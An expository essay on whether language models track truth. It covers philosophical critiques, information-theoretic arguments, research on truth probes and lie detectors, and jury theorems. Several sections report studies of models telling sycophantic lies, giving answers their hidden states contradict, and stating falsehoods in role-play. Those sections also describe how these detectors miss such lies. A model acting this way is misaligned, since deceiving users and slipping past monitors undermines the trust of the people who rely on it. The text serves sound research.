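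*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) quotes a passage in which Shanahan accepts that a model can contain knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does. He denies that it has beliefs or that its internal mechanisms can be sensitive to whether the text it predicts is true. But an encyclopedia has no beliefs either, and its entry on Burundi would still be different if Burundi were north of Rwanda. A model's mechanisms could therefore be sensitive to truth even if Shanahan is right that it has no beliefs.

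A question about text can be answered without studying text. Suppose someone has to guess what date a good almanac will print for the next solar eclipse. One reliable way is to calculate when the eclipse will happen.

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of the word. Language Log's blog post about their work, *ChatGPT is bullshit*, quotes Frankfurt's definition. A liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs, while a bullshitter may well say something true but misrepresents what he is up to, which Frankfurt calls his "enterprise".

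Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish soft bullshit, which only requires indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about one's aims. They are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit. They think it either has no intentions, and so doesn't intend to tell the truth, or has intentions that its design directs toward producing convincing text. They are less sure that it produces hard bullshit, because that depends on what counts as an intention, which is disputed.

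A thermometer tracks temperature without caring about it. Hicks and his co-authors accept that an indifferent source can do better than chance, since true sentences are more common in human writing than false ones. They also acknowledge that nobody calls a rock a bullshitter, though it too is indifferent to truth. They reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like a sincere assertion. That resemblance is a good reason not to treat confident wording as a sign of accuracy, but it doesn't show how often the text is accurate or why.

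Bottou and Schölkopf (2023), in *Borges and AI*, compare language models to the stories of Jorge Luis Borges. They imagine an infinite collection of every text that a person could read and find plausible. A machine searches this collection for the words written so far, picks one occurrence at random, and prints the word that follows. It follows only "narrative necessity", meaning whatever the story so far requires. It borrows purported facts from its training text and fills the gaps with inventions, and either may be true or false. If a user writes like a professor correcting a mediocre student, the machine's plausible reply is what a mediocre student would write.

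Bottou and Schölkopf argue in their 2025 article, *The Fiction Machine*, that people are fiction machines too, and they don't mean the term as an insult. Their reason is that we understand a historical battle partly by imagining how it would have gone in better weather or if the general had decided differently.

Their imaginary collection differs from a real corpus because it would include histories in which Apollo 11 landed, crashed or never took off, no matter what had happened in 1969. A machine that picks from it at random is more likely to pick the true history only if something makes that history more common. In a real corpus, the landing made the true history more common by shaping what people wrote.

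*Language Without Propositions* (2026) argues that models lack propositions, meaning claims that can be true or false, such as that Paris is the capital of France. It describes a truth representation problem, which is that models represent meaning at the level of tokens, while truth belongs to whole sentences. A separate truth source problem is that neither the training text nor the user reliably marks which claims are true. Solving one would not solve the other, since a model trained only on true sentences might still represent them badly. The paper also distinguishes models from Frankfurt's bullshitter, who disregards the truth but could tell it if he wanted to, because it holds that models have no concept of truth.

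The argument from tokens does not show that models lack propositions. An encyclopedia consists of letters, which are neither true nor false, but their arrangement still expresses claims. The paper's better evidence is that models confidently assert things that appear nowhere in their training text. This could happen because they have no propositions, or because they represent many facts well but have to produce something when asked about the others. To decide between these explanations, researchers have to look inside the models, which truth probes are designed to do.

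### Truth as a means to another goal

Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a language model's output is just a choice among likely tokens. But they argue that its internal mechanisms may still be sensitive to truth, because telling true claims from false ones may be very useful for working out which tokens are likely. They compare the model to an investor who cares only about her returns but still needs beliefs about companies to decide what to buy.

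Levinstein and Herrmann also compare training to evolution, which is a closer match because it involves no one with a goal. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, whether or not they are right about anything. But an owl that misjudges a mouse's location goes hungry, so selection for reproduction has produced owls that are good at locating mice. They quote the philosopher W. V. Quine, who observed that creatures that are always wrong in their inductions tend to die before they reproduce.

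However, selection does not always favour finding out the truth. Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass, and one rustle in twenty is a predator. The animal loses 1 unit of energy by running away, 2 by looking first and 100 by getting caught. On average, it loses 5 units if it ignores every rustle, 2.05 if it looks first and runs only when necessary, and 1 if it runs every time. Selection therefore favours an animal that always runs and never learns what caused the rustle. Levinstein and Herrmann cite several models of when an organism does better by learning from its surroundings and when it does better with a fixed response, as well as work on cases where misperceiving the payoffs is an advantage.

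All this is enough to reject the premise that the goal of training determines what a system does. It doesn't prove that any particular model tracks truth, and Levinstein and Herrmann don't say it does. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. They also accept that a sceptic could grant that a model keeps track of something useful, yet doubt that what it tracks is the kind of thing that can be true or false.

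That doubt matters more for belief than for tracking as defined earlier, which only requires that different facts would have led to different answers.

### When prediction needs the facts

The premise that a system can predict text without regard to truth is correct for some texts and wrong for others. To measure the difference, let $C$ be the cues a predictor already uses, such as topic and style, let $W$ be the words that come next, and let $F$ be some fact. The lowest average loss the predictor can reach with $C$ alone is the entropy $H(W \mid C)$, a measure of how uncertain $W$ still is for someone who has only $C$. If the predictor also uses the fact, the lowest loss is $H(W \mid C, F)$. The fact therefore saves

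$$I(W; F \mid C) = H(W \mid C) - H(W \mid C, F).$$

Statisticians call this the conditional mutual information. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when, given the cues, what people write does not vary with the fact.

Suppose a corpus contains many sums of two three-digit numbers, with every pair equally common. Writers give the right total 99% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other possible totals. A predictor that uses only the frequency of each total has a loss of about 7.3, while one that adds correctly has a loss of about 0.13. A predictor probably could not get near 0.13 on all these sums without either adding or memorising the answers.

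**Experimental results.** Suppose half of all new drugs work, and published reports give the right verdict 90% of the time. A predictor that knew nothing about which drugs worked would have a loss of 0.69 on the word "effective" or "ineffective". One that knew which drugs worked would have a loss of 0.33. Before a trial, no one knows whether the drug works, but a model might be able to guess from similar drugs. If its guesses were right 75% of the time, its loss would be 0.61, so even a partial dependence on the facts lowers the loss. But if every report called its drug effective whether or not it worked, knowing the truth would not lower the loss at all.

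The later chapters of a history work similarly. Someone who has read a history of the Second World War up to the end of 1942 can predict much more of the next chapter if they know what happened in 1943, which a language model can learn from other books about the war. Knowledge of real events helps much less with a novel set in an invented war, so the model has to rely on the plot and on what novelists usually do.

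Plenty of text hardly depends on the facts. Examples include horoscopes, advertising slogans, and the octopus's "Cool idea, great job!", which people write whether a catapult is good or bad.

A predictor may need the truth even to predict falsehoods. A page of homework might contain a pupil's answers and a teacher's ticks and crosses. Knowing the right answer makes it much easier to predict whether the next mark is a tick. Knowing the right method, and which step pupils tend to get wrong, helps to predict the pupil's next mistake. A model could therefore work out the correct answer and then write a wrong one because the pupil would probably get it wrong, as in Bottou and Schölkopf's case of the mediocre student.

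### When the truth is the cheapest way to predict

A model has a limited number of parameters, so it learns a fact only if doing so reduces loss enough to justify the parameters used. Suppose a fact comes up only twice in the corpus, and knowing it reduces loss by 3 units each time. Learning it reduces loss by 6 units in total. Learning to add reduces loss by about 7 units per sum, or about 7 million units over a million sums. Addition is also compact, because a single procedure handles all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, while a table would need an entry for each.

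A model can use a superficial cue to give the right answer without relying on the relevant fact, even when that fact comes up often. Bender and Koller describe how BERT, an earlier language model, did remarkably well on a test of whether it understood arguments. Other researchers found that certain words gave away the answers. When they added negated versions of the questions, so that those words no longer helped, BERT's performance dropped to chance. On a separate test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT had relied on how much the two sentences overlapped, and it scored well below chance on examples where overlap was misleading. In both cases, the original scores had looked like evidence of understanding.

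*Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, an article in Communications of the ACM, describes an experiment on what a model learns when prediction depends on a small, well-defined world. Charles Jin, a doctoral student at MIT, trained a model on programs for a simulated robot, together with the programs' inputs and outputs. Early in training, the model wrote random instructions. By the midpoint, its syntax was correct, but its programs still didn't control the robot properly. About three-quarters of the way through, it was writing correct programs for more than 90% of the prompts. Further tests suggested that it was tracking the robot's position and direction.

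Bender and Koller had imagined a similar test, in which a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no inputs or outputs, has to run a program. They thought this would be impossible, but conceded that real Java code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner able to interpret these might learn what the code means. Jin's model had inputs and outputs too, so its success doesn't refute their argument about pure form. But ordinary text is also full of such pairs, since people write down questions with their answers and experiments with their results. A real corpus is therefore much less like pure form than the one in the thought experiment.

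In the other, less encouraging experiment, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on taxi journeys in New York, and it learned to produce usable routes through Manhattan. When they reconstructed the street map implied by its internal state, they found flyovers and connections between streets that don't exist. When they introduced closures and diversions, the model proposed impossible routes. It had been trained to get ordinary journeys right, and a badly wrong map was good enough for that. Its accuracy on those journeys was therefore weak evidence of how its answers would change if the streets changed.

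Levinstein describes what language models build as "abstracted hypotheses about how some components of the world work", and says these exist alongside shallower rules of thumb. If he is right, the same model could track truth in arithmetic but rely elsewhere on a stock phrase or a word that gives away the answer.

### One word at a time

Kalai and colleagues argue that, statistically, writing one word at a time explains a model's errors no better than speaking one word at a time explains a person's. Any probability distribution over whole texts also gives a probability for each next word, so a source that produces only truths could produce them word by word.

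A machine that writes "Paris is in France" half the time and "Rome is in Italy" the other half never writes anything false. Its first word is "Paris" or "Rome" with equal probability, and after "Paris is in" it gives "France" a probability of 100%.

Kalai and colleagues explicitly leave computation out of their analysis, though it might matter. A network does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it can begin a sentence that it has no good way to finish. After "Adam Kalai was born on", the natural continuation is a date, whether or not the model has learned the right one. But on their account, errors arise mainly from fitting a model to the distribution of language, and would arise even if the training text contained no mistakes or the system composed whole paragraphs at once.

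### Training beyond prediction

The premise that developers train a model only to predict text is true of base models, but most chatbots get further training on human ratings, checked answers, or both.

Shanahan thinks training on ratings changes little, because the question just becomes which words are likely to come next and would also please the raters. That is a fair description when raters reward whatever sounds good. But raters can also check facts, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training reduces how often models repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

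The argument fails more clearly when the reward doesn't depend on a person's opinion. To solve Math Olympiad problems, Google's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language, and a program checks each one. If the proof fails, the model has to try again. An invalid proof earns no reward, however much it resembles the proofs in the training text.

Bottou and Schölkopf suggested building separate "verification machines" to check the fiction machine's stories against sources such as train timetables. They left open whether further training could turn one kind of machine into the other. AlphaProof keeps the two separate: a language model proposes proofs, and a checker rejects the invalid ones. This works because mathematical proofs can be checked regardless of how common an answer is, but most questions people ask a chatbot have no comparable check.

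### No guarantee, but no proof of inability

The sceptical argument can be repaired by weakening its conclusion. Training on prediction rewards a model for depending on a fact only where that dependence lowers the loss. For some facts it doesn't lower the loss at all, and for others a simpler cue lowers it nearly as much. So a base model's training does not guarantee that its answers track any given fact. This version is sound, and some of the critics claim no more than this. The abstract of *The Fiction Machine* (2024), a conference talk with the same title as the later article, describes a machine that "cannot be expected to say the truth", which is a weaker claim than that it can't track truth.

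The claim that a text predictor cannot track truth holds only in special cases. A model cannot track a fact that has affected neither its training nor its current input, such as the weather on B's island after the octopus cuts the cable, but neither could a human with the same information. Where the facts did shape the text, the argument does not rule out a model learning how the text depends on them, and training strongly favors learning this for sums.

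## Whether models represent truth separately from likelihood

Before a language model predicts the next token, it turns the text so far into long lists of numbers. Researchers can check whether those numbers differ between true and false statements, whatever the model goes on to write. They usually use a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on those numbers. Many probes separate true statements from false ones very well, but it is harder to tell whether a probe detects truth or something that usually goes with it, such as likely wording.

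### How to build a truth probe

A model consists of a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called a hidden state, which the model computes from that token and the ones before it. Levinstein and Herrmann describe the standard procedure:

1. Collect statements that are clearly true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Alan Turing invented the power loom", and label them.
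2. Run each statement through the model and save the hidden state $h$ at one layer for a token at or near the end. Information only flows forwards, so earlier tokens can't reflect the whole statement.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from $h$ alone, without seeing the text.
4. Test the classifier on new statements, preferably about other topics.

The simplest classifiers are linear. They compute

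$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where training chooses the list of weights $w$ and the number $b$. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and a statement further along it gets a higher score. An even simpler method skips the training and sets $w=\mu_T-\mu_F$, the average hidden state of the true statements minus that of the false ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a linear probe on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, that was right about 94% of a test set of clear truths and lies.

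A score like that shows that something in the hidden states predicts the labels. But researchers can only label statements whose truth nobody disputes, and those that are true also tend to be widely believed and printed in textbooks. "Paris is in France" is true, likely as text and commonly believed, while "Paris is in Japan" is none of these. A probe that detected any one of the three properties would classify both statements correctly. The probe might also have detected whether the speaker in the text would make the statement. To rule out one of these alternatives, researchers need to test the probe on statements that are true but lack that property, or false but have it.

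### Early probes and the word "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements about five topics and tested them on a sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with LLaMA 30b, and their best probes scored between 69% and 97%, depending on the topic and layer. A probe that succeeds on a new topic is unlikely to have merely memorised the topics it was trained on.

Probes that had scored 81% to 83% on scientific facts scored only 37% to 41% when the statements were negated with the word "not", where guessing would give about 50%. A probe that ignored "not" completely would have scored about 18%, so these probes largely ignored it. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data raised the score on negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

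Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels. It takes pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and trains a probe to give them scores $p^+$ and $p^-$ that minimise

$$(1-p^+-p^-)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The squared difference from 1 is smallest when the scores for a claim and its negation add up to 1, as their probabilities should. The other term stops the probe from scoring everything 0.5. Burns and colleagues reported that the probe's accuracy was often above 80%, and slightly higher than that of the models' own answers. Because the method uses no labels, the probe can't learn labellers' mistakes.

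The method can easily find something other than truth, though. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on LLaMA 30b, accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave an average score of 0.97 to statements without "not" and 0.04 to statements with it. These scores satisfy the formula almost perfectly. A probe for what most people believe would also satisfy it, since people who believe a claim don't usually believe its negation.

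Later work suggests that the failure on negations is less fundamental than it looked. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on plain facts at every layer. From layer 4, the probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, but up to layer 10 they classified negated statements almost exactly backwards. In the middle layers, they classified both kinds well. Early layers may encode only the association between Paris and France, for example, with "not" taken into account in later layers.

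### Truth or likely wording

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark built sets of simple true and false statements, including negated ones, and reported in 2023 that a direction learned on some sets also separated true from false statements in others. As a control, they trained probes on text that stated no facts but ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes were poor at separating true from false statements, particularly negated ones, where the true version was often the less likely text. Likelihood alone therefore can't explain the results of their truth probes.

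*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the published probes with a classifier that saw only the words of each statement. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the classifier scored 50% on negated Spanish–English translations, the same as guessing. The probes scored 96% with a 13-billion-parameter model and 99% with a 70-billion-parameter one, so surface wording can't explain that transfer. Probes trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements did much worse, scoring 7% with the smaller model and 55% with the larger one. The smaller model's probe had probably learned to detect whether the bigger number came first.

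von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, set truth against three rivals directly:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers. The model then gives the next wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.
- **A character's belief.** The prompt says that a character privately holds a false belief, for example that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to express it.
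- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the wrong one, "[11]", follows it.

Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests. The researchers then trained a linear probe on elementary facts and on examples in which answers conflicted with instructions. It passed all three, so neither likelihood in context nor compliance can fully explain this probe's results. All nine probes were linear and differed mainly in their training data, so the earlier failures don't show that the models lacked a separate signal for truth.

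*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found the same problem in a more extreme form. When researchers fitted a probe only to cases where the model followed its instructions, the probe couldn't distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer. A probe fitted to mixed cases, where the two sometimes differed, recovered the truth perfectly from the final layer. Testing the original probe on more cases of the same kind would not have revealed the mistake.

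### Truth or what the speaker would say

A model can play Charles Darwin and assert that an aether carries light waves, as many of his contemporaries thought. If a truth probe measures what the current speaker would say, its score for that claim should rise sharply during the role-play.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with 15 historical characters. They scaled the truth probe's scores so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers per character made it play the parts convincingly, but raised the score of false claims from the character's era by only 0.05. Prompting the model to role-play, without training, also changed what it wrote much more than it changed the probe's scores. A separate probe for claims that the character would endorse had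 a direction almost perpendicular to the truth probe's. "What this speaker would say" is therefore a poor explanation of what the truth probe measures.

The separation is incomplete. Role-play did favour falsehoods that the character would accept over those it would reject. A more intensive method of character training raised the score of the accepted falsehoods by 0.12. Training on bad medical advice, which can make a model behave badly in many unrelated ways, raised the score of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. Some kinds of training seem to change what the model represents as true as well as what it says.

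von Klinski and colleagues point out that Sturgeon and colleagues put the test statements in the user's part of the conversation, so the model might never have produced those statements itself. They collected 8,916 answers that three models did write, half of them while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. When they placed both the true and the false answer after the same character prompt, many of the earlier probes failed. Those probes may have relied on differences between prompts, or on how well an answer suited its prompt.

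### What happens when the wording is unfamiliar

A model that knows a fact should recognise it in an unusual form. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos and stray punctuation to statements, reordered their words as Yoda does in *Star Wars*, or translated the statements into French and Spanish. They used perplexity, $e$ raised to the average log-loss per token, to measure how unfamiliar the altered statements were to each model. They trained new probes on these statements, so a poor result couldn't be due only to using an old probe on new kinds of text.

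The probes were scored by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. On simple statements in their original form, probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96. Scores fell as perplexity rose, across four model families and four datasets. The model's own answers about whether each statement was true got worse even faster. Probe scores still fell when the test included only questions that the model normally answered correctly, and with one type of probe they fell most steeply for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B.

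This doesn't mean that the probes were measuring likelihood. The changes made both true and false statements less likely, and the model became worse at telling them apart. Some loss is to be expected, since people also find badly garbled sentences hard to judge. But translation into French, which doesn't garble a sentence, sharply reduced the separation without measurably raising perplexity. Adding "not" made no difference once the researchers had trained a probe on negated statements, which suggests that the early failures came from the probes rather than the models.

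### True, false and neither

A probe with two labels has to classify every statement as true or false, even one about a place that never appeared in the model's training data. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) adds a third label, "neither", for cases where the model has learned too little to support either a statement or its negation. The paper also rejects the common assumptions that the last token's representation contains all the evidence about a statement's truth and that a researcher's label matches what the model has learned. For example, "Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model may have no information about Bissau.

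Their method trains separate detectors for statements that are true, false or neither, applies them to every token, and combines the results. They tested it on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The "neither" statements used invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

Standard probes often confidently labelled these inventions as true or false, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model directly, though models tended to overuse one answer when asked. The new method did better both on the topics it was trained on and on new ones. A single scale from false to true would require the method's directions for "true" and "false" to be exact opposites, and they were far from that.

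The third signal might be narrower than the label "neither" implies, because all the examples contain made-up words and a detector could succeed by responding to unfamiliar names. A more natural test would use real people and places in claims the model has no basis for evaluating. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad agree that their invented statements need further validation.

### How prediction could produce a truth direction

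*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training on prediction produces a signal for truth because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a claim that the Moon landing was a hoax makes a claim that the Earth is flat more likely later on the same page.

They tested the idea in an artificial language. Each text names two subjects and gives an attribute for each, such as a country and its capital. With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random choices from a very long list. Suppose a model has memorised the correct attributes and has to predict the second one. If it ignores whether the first was correct, it gives the memorised answer a probability of $\rho$ and spreads the rest over the list. If it checks the first attribute,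 it knows which kind of text it is reading. The check reduces its average loss by

$$H(\rho)=-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho).$$

The saving is 0.69 per prediction at $\rho=0.5$ but only 0.056 at $\rho=0.99$. The smaller saving was still enough for a small network's hidden states to separate true texts from false ones. The network memorised the attributes within about 1,000 batches of examples, and the separation appeared suddenly after about 7,500. When every text was true, the check saved nothing, and no such separation appeared in these networks.

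The network compares the attribute in the text with the one it has memorised. When they match, parts of the hidden state cancel out, leaving a smaller vector. A later step rescales every vector to a standard length, which amplifies what is left and makes the next prediction more confident. The true and false texts use the same words, so this mechanism doesn't depend on style. The experiment therefore shows that a truth direction need not be a detector of encyclopedic prose.

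Llama-3-8B showed some of the same behaviour. After two false sentences, it gave the correct ending of the next sentence a probability about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones. Adding a multiple of $\mu_T-\mu_F$ to its hidden states tended to raise the probability again. The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, events labelled as certainly false occurred together about twice as often as expected by chance. But that label marks events an article presents as not having happened, such as a cancelled meeting, and reporting such an event isn't making a false claim.

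A more basic limitation is that the "correct" attribute in this experiment is the one that occurs most often with its subject. If 550 passages in the Harrow Bridge example had named Reed, the contractor, and only 450 had named Marlow, the real designer, the same mechanism would mark "Reed" as true.

### True claims that few people believe

The hardest alternative to rule out is that models represent common belief rather than truth. The falsehoods about aether don't settle the matter, because people today reject them, so current opinion agrees with the truth. The likelihood test by von Klinski and colleagues doesn't settle it either, because it uses the prompt to make a false answer likely instead of testing a falsehood that is common in the training text.

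In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and averaged the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers. They then used the resulting direction to choose answers to other questions from the set. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this method chose the right answer 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 29% to 40% for choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability.

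There are several reasons to be cautious about this result, which looks like strong evidence that models represent unpopular truths. A direction learned from school science questions didn't work on TruthfulQA, so the method needed labelled examples of misconceptions. Correct answers to such questions may share a sceptical tone, and the method could have learned that tone, rather than truth, from 50 examples. Part of the gap may come from the baseline, since Holtzman and colleagues raised a similar score by 25 percentage points by correcting for wording alone. The paper has also appeared under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so its claims may have changed in revision.

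A more decisive test would train a probe only on undisputed facts, then apply it to unpopular truths and popular falsehoods that match in tone and wording. If the truths scored higher even where the falsehoods appeared more often in the training text, common belief could not explain the result. None of the probes described here has passed such a test.

### When the probe and the answer disagree

Sometimes a model gives a wrong answer while a probe on its hidden states points to the right one. It is tempting to say that the model knows the truth and is lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked for this in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On GPT-J, the probe beat the model's own answers on all three of their datasets, but by very different amounts:

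| Dataset | Model's answer | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| General yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Science exam questions (SciQ) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| True and false claims (CREAK) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Most disagreements occurred where the probe, the model or both were unsure. Often the model was confidently wrong and the probe's estimate was close to 50%, so the probe's main advantage was better calibration. In other cases, the probe and the model did better on different questions, which is why combining them helped most on the science exam. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were rare, except on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors.

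The comparison also favours the probe because the probe had learned from labelled examples and the model had not. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on questions with correct answers, the model beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. A probe can therefore outperform a model because of the probe's training, even when the model's answers match what it represents as true.

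In newer models, some disagreements arise because the prompt gives the model a role, such as Darwin or a flat-earther, that calls for false statements. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) examined sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one of five kinds of truth worked well on the others but failed to detect sycophantic lies. Training on all the kinds of data together fixed this. The failure was worse in chat models than in base models, so post-training seems to change how a model represents this kind of falsehood.

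Asking the model which side is right doesn't settle a disagreement. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that classifiers given only the input could match models at predicting labels derived from the models' hidden states. Doing well at such a task therefore doesn't prove that a model can read its internal state.

### What would count as a belief

A signal can carry information about truth without being a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for counting a representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and current truth directions only partly meet them.

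The accuracy criterion requires a model to be right about things it has had a good chance to learn, but not about free will or next year's economy. Probes meet this criterion very well on simple facts, but a probe that detected common belief rather than truth would also do very well on them.

If a model represents truth coherently, a claim and its negation should get opposite scores, and paraphrases should get similar ones. The representation should also handle combined claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Probes on middle layers now handle simple negation. They do much worse with typos and translations, which is a problem because a belief about Paris shouldn't depend on how someone spells the sentence.

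Uniformity requires the same method of reading the hidden states to work across subjects. The evidence for this is mixed. Directions in the hidden states that separate true from false statements transfer between several kinds of factual statement, but often not to misconceptions or sycophantic lies. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites several studies that found weak transfer between datasets, and one that improved it by training on many datasets at once. The improvement is useful for building a lie detector, but it is weaker evidence of a single representation of truth, because a probe trained this way might combine several separate signals.

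Use is the requirement that the model rely on the representation to decide what to write. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false and it then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. Experiments have mostly tested simpler effects. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that moving hidden states along a truth direction changed the probability of the correct word more than that of a random one. The effect was almost three times as large for their own probe as for the simple difference of averages. Sturgeon and colleagues found a weaker connection in conversation. When they challenged false claims that a model had made in character, it defended about 7% of those with low probe scores and 27% of those with high ones.

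## When the most probable answer is the correct one

A language model can give a correct answer without an internal signal for truth if its training text makes that answer the most probable one. For a base model that matches its corpus, the most probable answer is the one writers give most often in the context at hand. Whether that answer is correct depends mainly on how often the writers are right, whether they make the same mistakes, and how much each of them writes. Long before language models existed, mathematicians worked out some of the conditions under which the most common answer among voters is correct.

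### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first result of this kind in 1785. Imagine a jury that settles a yes-or-no question by majority vote. Each juror is right with the same probability $p$, and the jurors are independent, meaning that whether one juror is right has no bearing on the chance that another is. For an odd number of jurors $n$, the probability that the majority is right is

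$$P_n=\sum_{m=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{m}\,p^m(1-p)^{n-m}.$$

If each juror is right 60% of the time, three jurors deciding by majority vote reach the correct verdict about 65% of the time, 25 jurors about 85%, and 101 jurors about 98%. If each is right only 40% of the time, the figures are 35%, 15% and 2%. A larger jury is therefore more likely to reach whichever verdict, right or wrong, each juror is more likely to choose.

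To see why, add two jurors to a jury of $n$. Their votes change the verdict only if the first $n$ jurors split as evenly as they can. If the wrong side leads by one vote, both newcomers have to be right to overturn it, and if the right side leads by one, both have to be wrong. The difference between the chances of these two events is

$$P_{n+2}-P_n=\binom{n}{(n+1)/2}\,\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr]^{(n+1)/2}\,(2p-1).$$

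The factor multiplying $2p-1$ is positive, so the extra jurors make a correct majority more likely exactly when $p$ is above one half. As the jury grows, the share of correct votes approaches $p$, so the chance of a correct majority approaches 100% if $p$ is above one half and zero if it is below.

Independence is a strong assumption, because jurors who never speak to each other may still hear the same lying witness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls such influences common causes and describes a version of the theorem that allows for them. Suppose the shared evidence is sound in 80% of cases, where each juror is right 60% of the time, and misleading in the other 20%, where each is right 40% of the time. A jury of 25 is then right about 71% of the time. No jury, however large, can do better than 80%, because adding jurors cancels out individual mistakes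 but doesn't correct misleading evidence.

The people who write the text in a corpus share many sources, such as textbooks, news agencies and each other's websites. A thousand passages may therefore provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones would.

### More than two answers

A yes-or-no question is the hardest case in one respect, because the correct answer needs more than half the votes. Most questions have many possible answers. In *Epistemic Democracy*, List and Goodin (2001) extended the theorem to votes in which the most common answer wins, even without a majority. If voters are independent and each is more likely to pick the correct answer than any particular wrong one, the correct answer is more likely to win than any other, and almost certain to win if there are enough voters.

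In one of their examples, each voter has a 35% chance of picking the correct option and chances of 20%, 15%, 15% and 15% of picking the four wrong ones. Although nearly two-thirds of voters are wrong on average, the correct option wins outright 51% of the time with 11 voters, 88% with 51 and 97% with 101.

The size of the lead matters a great deal. If each voter has a 21% chance of choosing the correct option and chances of 20%, 20%, 20% and 19% of choosing the others, even 301 voters put the correct one alone in first place only 31% of the time.

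A minority answer is one that fewer than half of the sources give. An answer is outnumbered if more sources give some other single answer. If 40% of sources say that the capital of Australia is Canberra, 35% say Sydney and 25% say Melbourne, then Canberra is a minority answer but is not outnumbered. When a question has only two possible answers, every minority answer is outnumbered. Choosing the most common answer can therefore recover the correct answer even when most sources are wrong, but not when a single wrong answer is more common than the correct one.

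### Temperature and counting votes

A model that samples at temperature 1 doesn't count votes. It does something more like drawing one ballot from the box and reading it out. Lowering the temperature brings it closer to a count. The formula for temperature given earlier implies that if two answers have probabilities $p_a$ and $p_b$ at temperature 1, their ratio at temperature $T$ is

$$\frac{p_a(T)}{p_b(T)}=\left(\frac{p_a}{p_b}\right)^{1/T}.$$

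If a model gives one answer twice the probability of another at a temperature of 1, the ratio rises to 4 to 1 at 0.5 and 1,024 to 1 at 0.1. Lowering the temperature widens the leading answer's advantage, whether that answer is right or wrong, but never changes which answer leads.

Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 20% and sixteen different errors have 5% each. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each answer has only one wording. At a temperature of 0.5, each probability is squared and then rescaled, so the correct answer gets

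$$\frac{0.20^2}{0.20^2+16\times 0.05^2}=\frac{0.04}{0.08}=50\%.$$

Now let one shared misconception take 35%, leaving nine errors with 5% each. The correct answer still has 20%, but the results are very different:

| Temperature | Correct answer when errors scatter | Correct answer with a shared misconception | The misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 35% |
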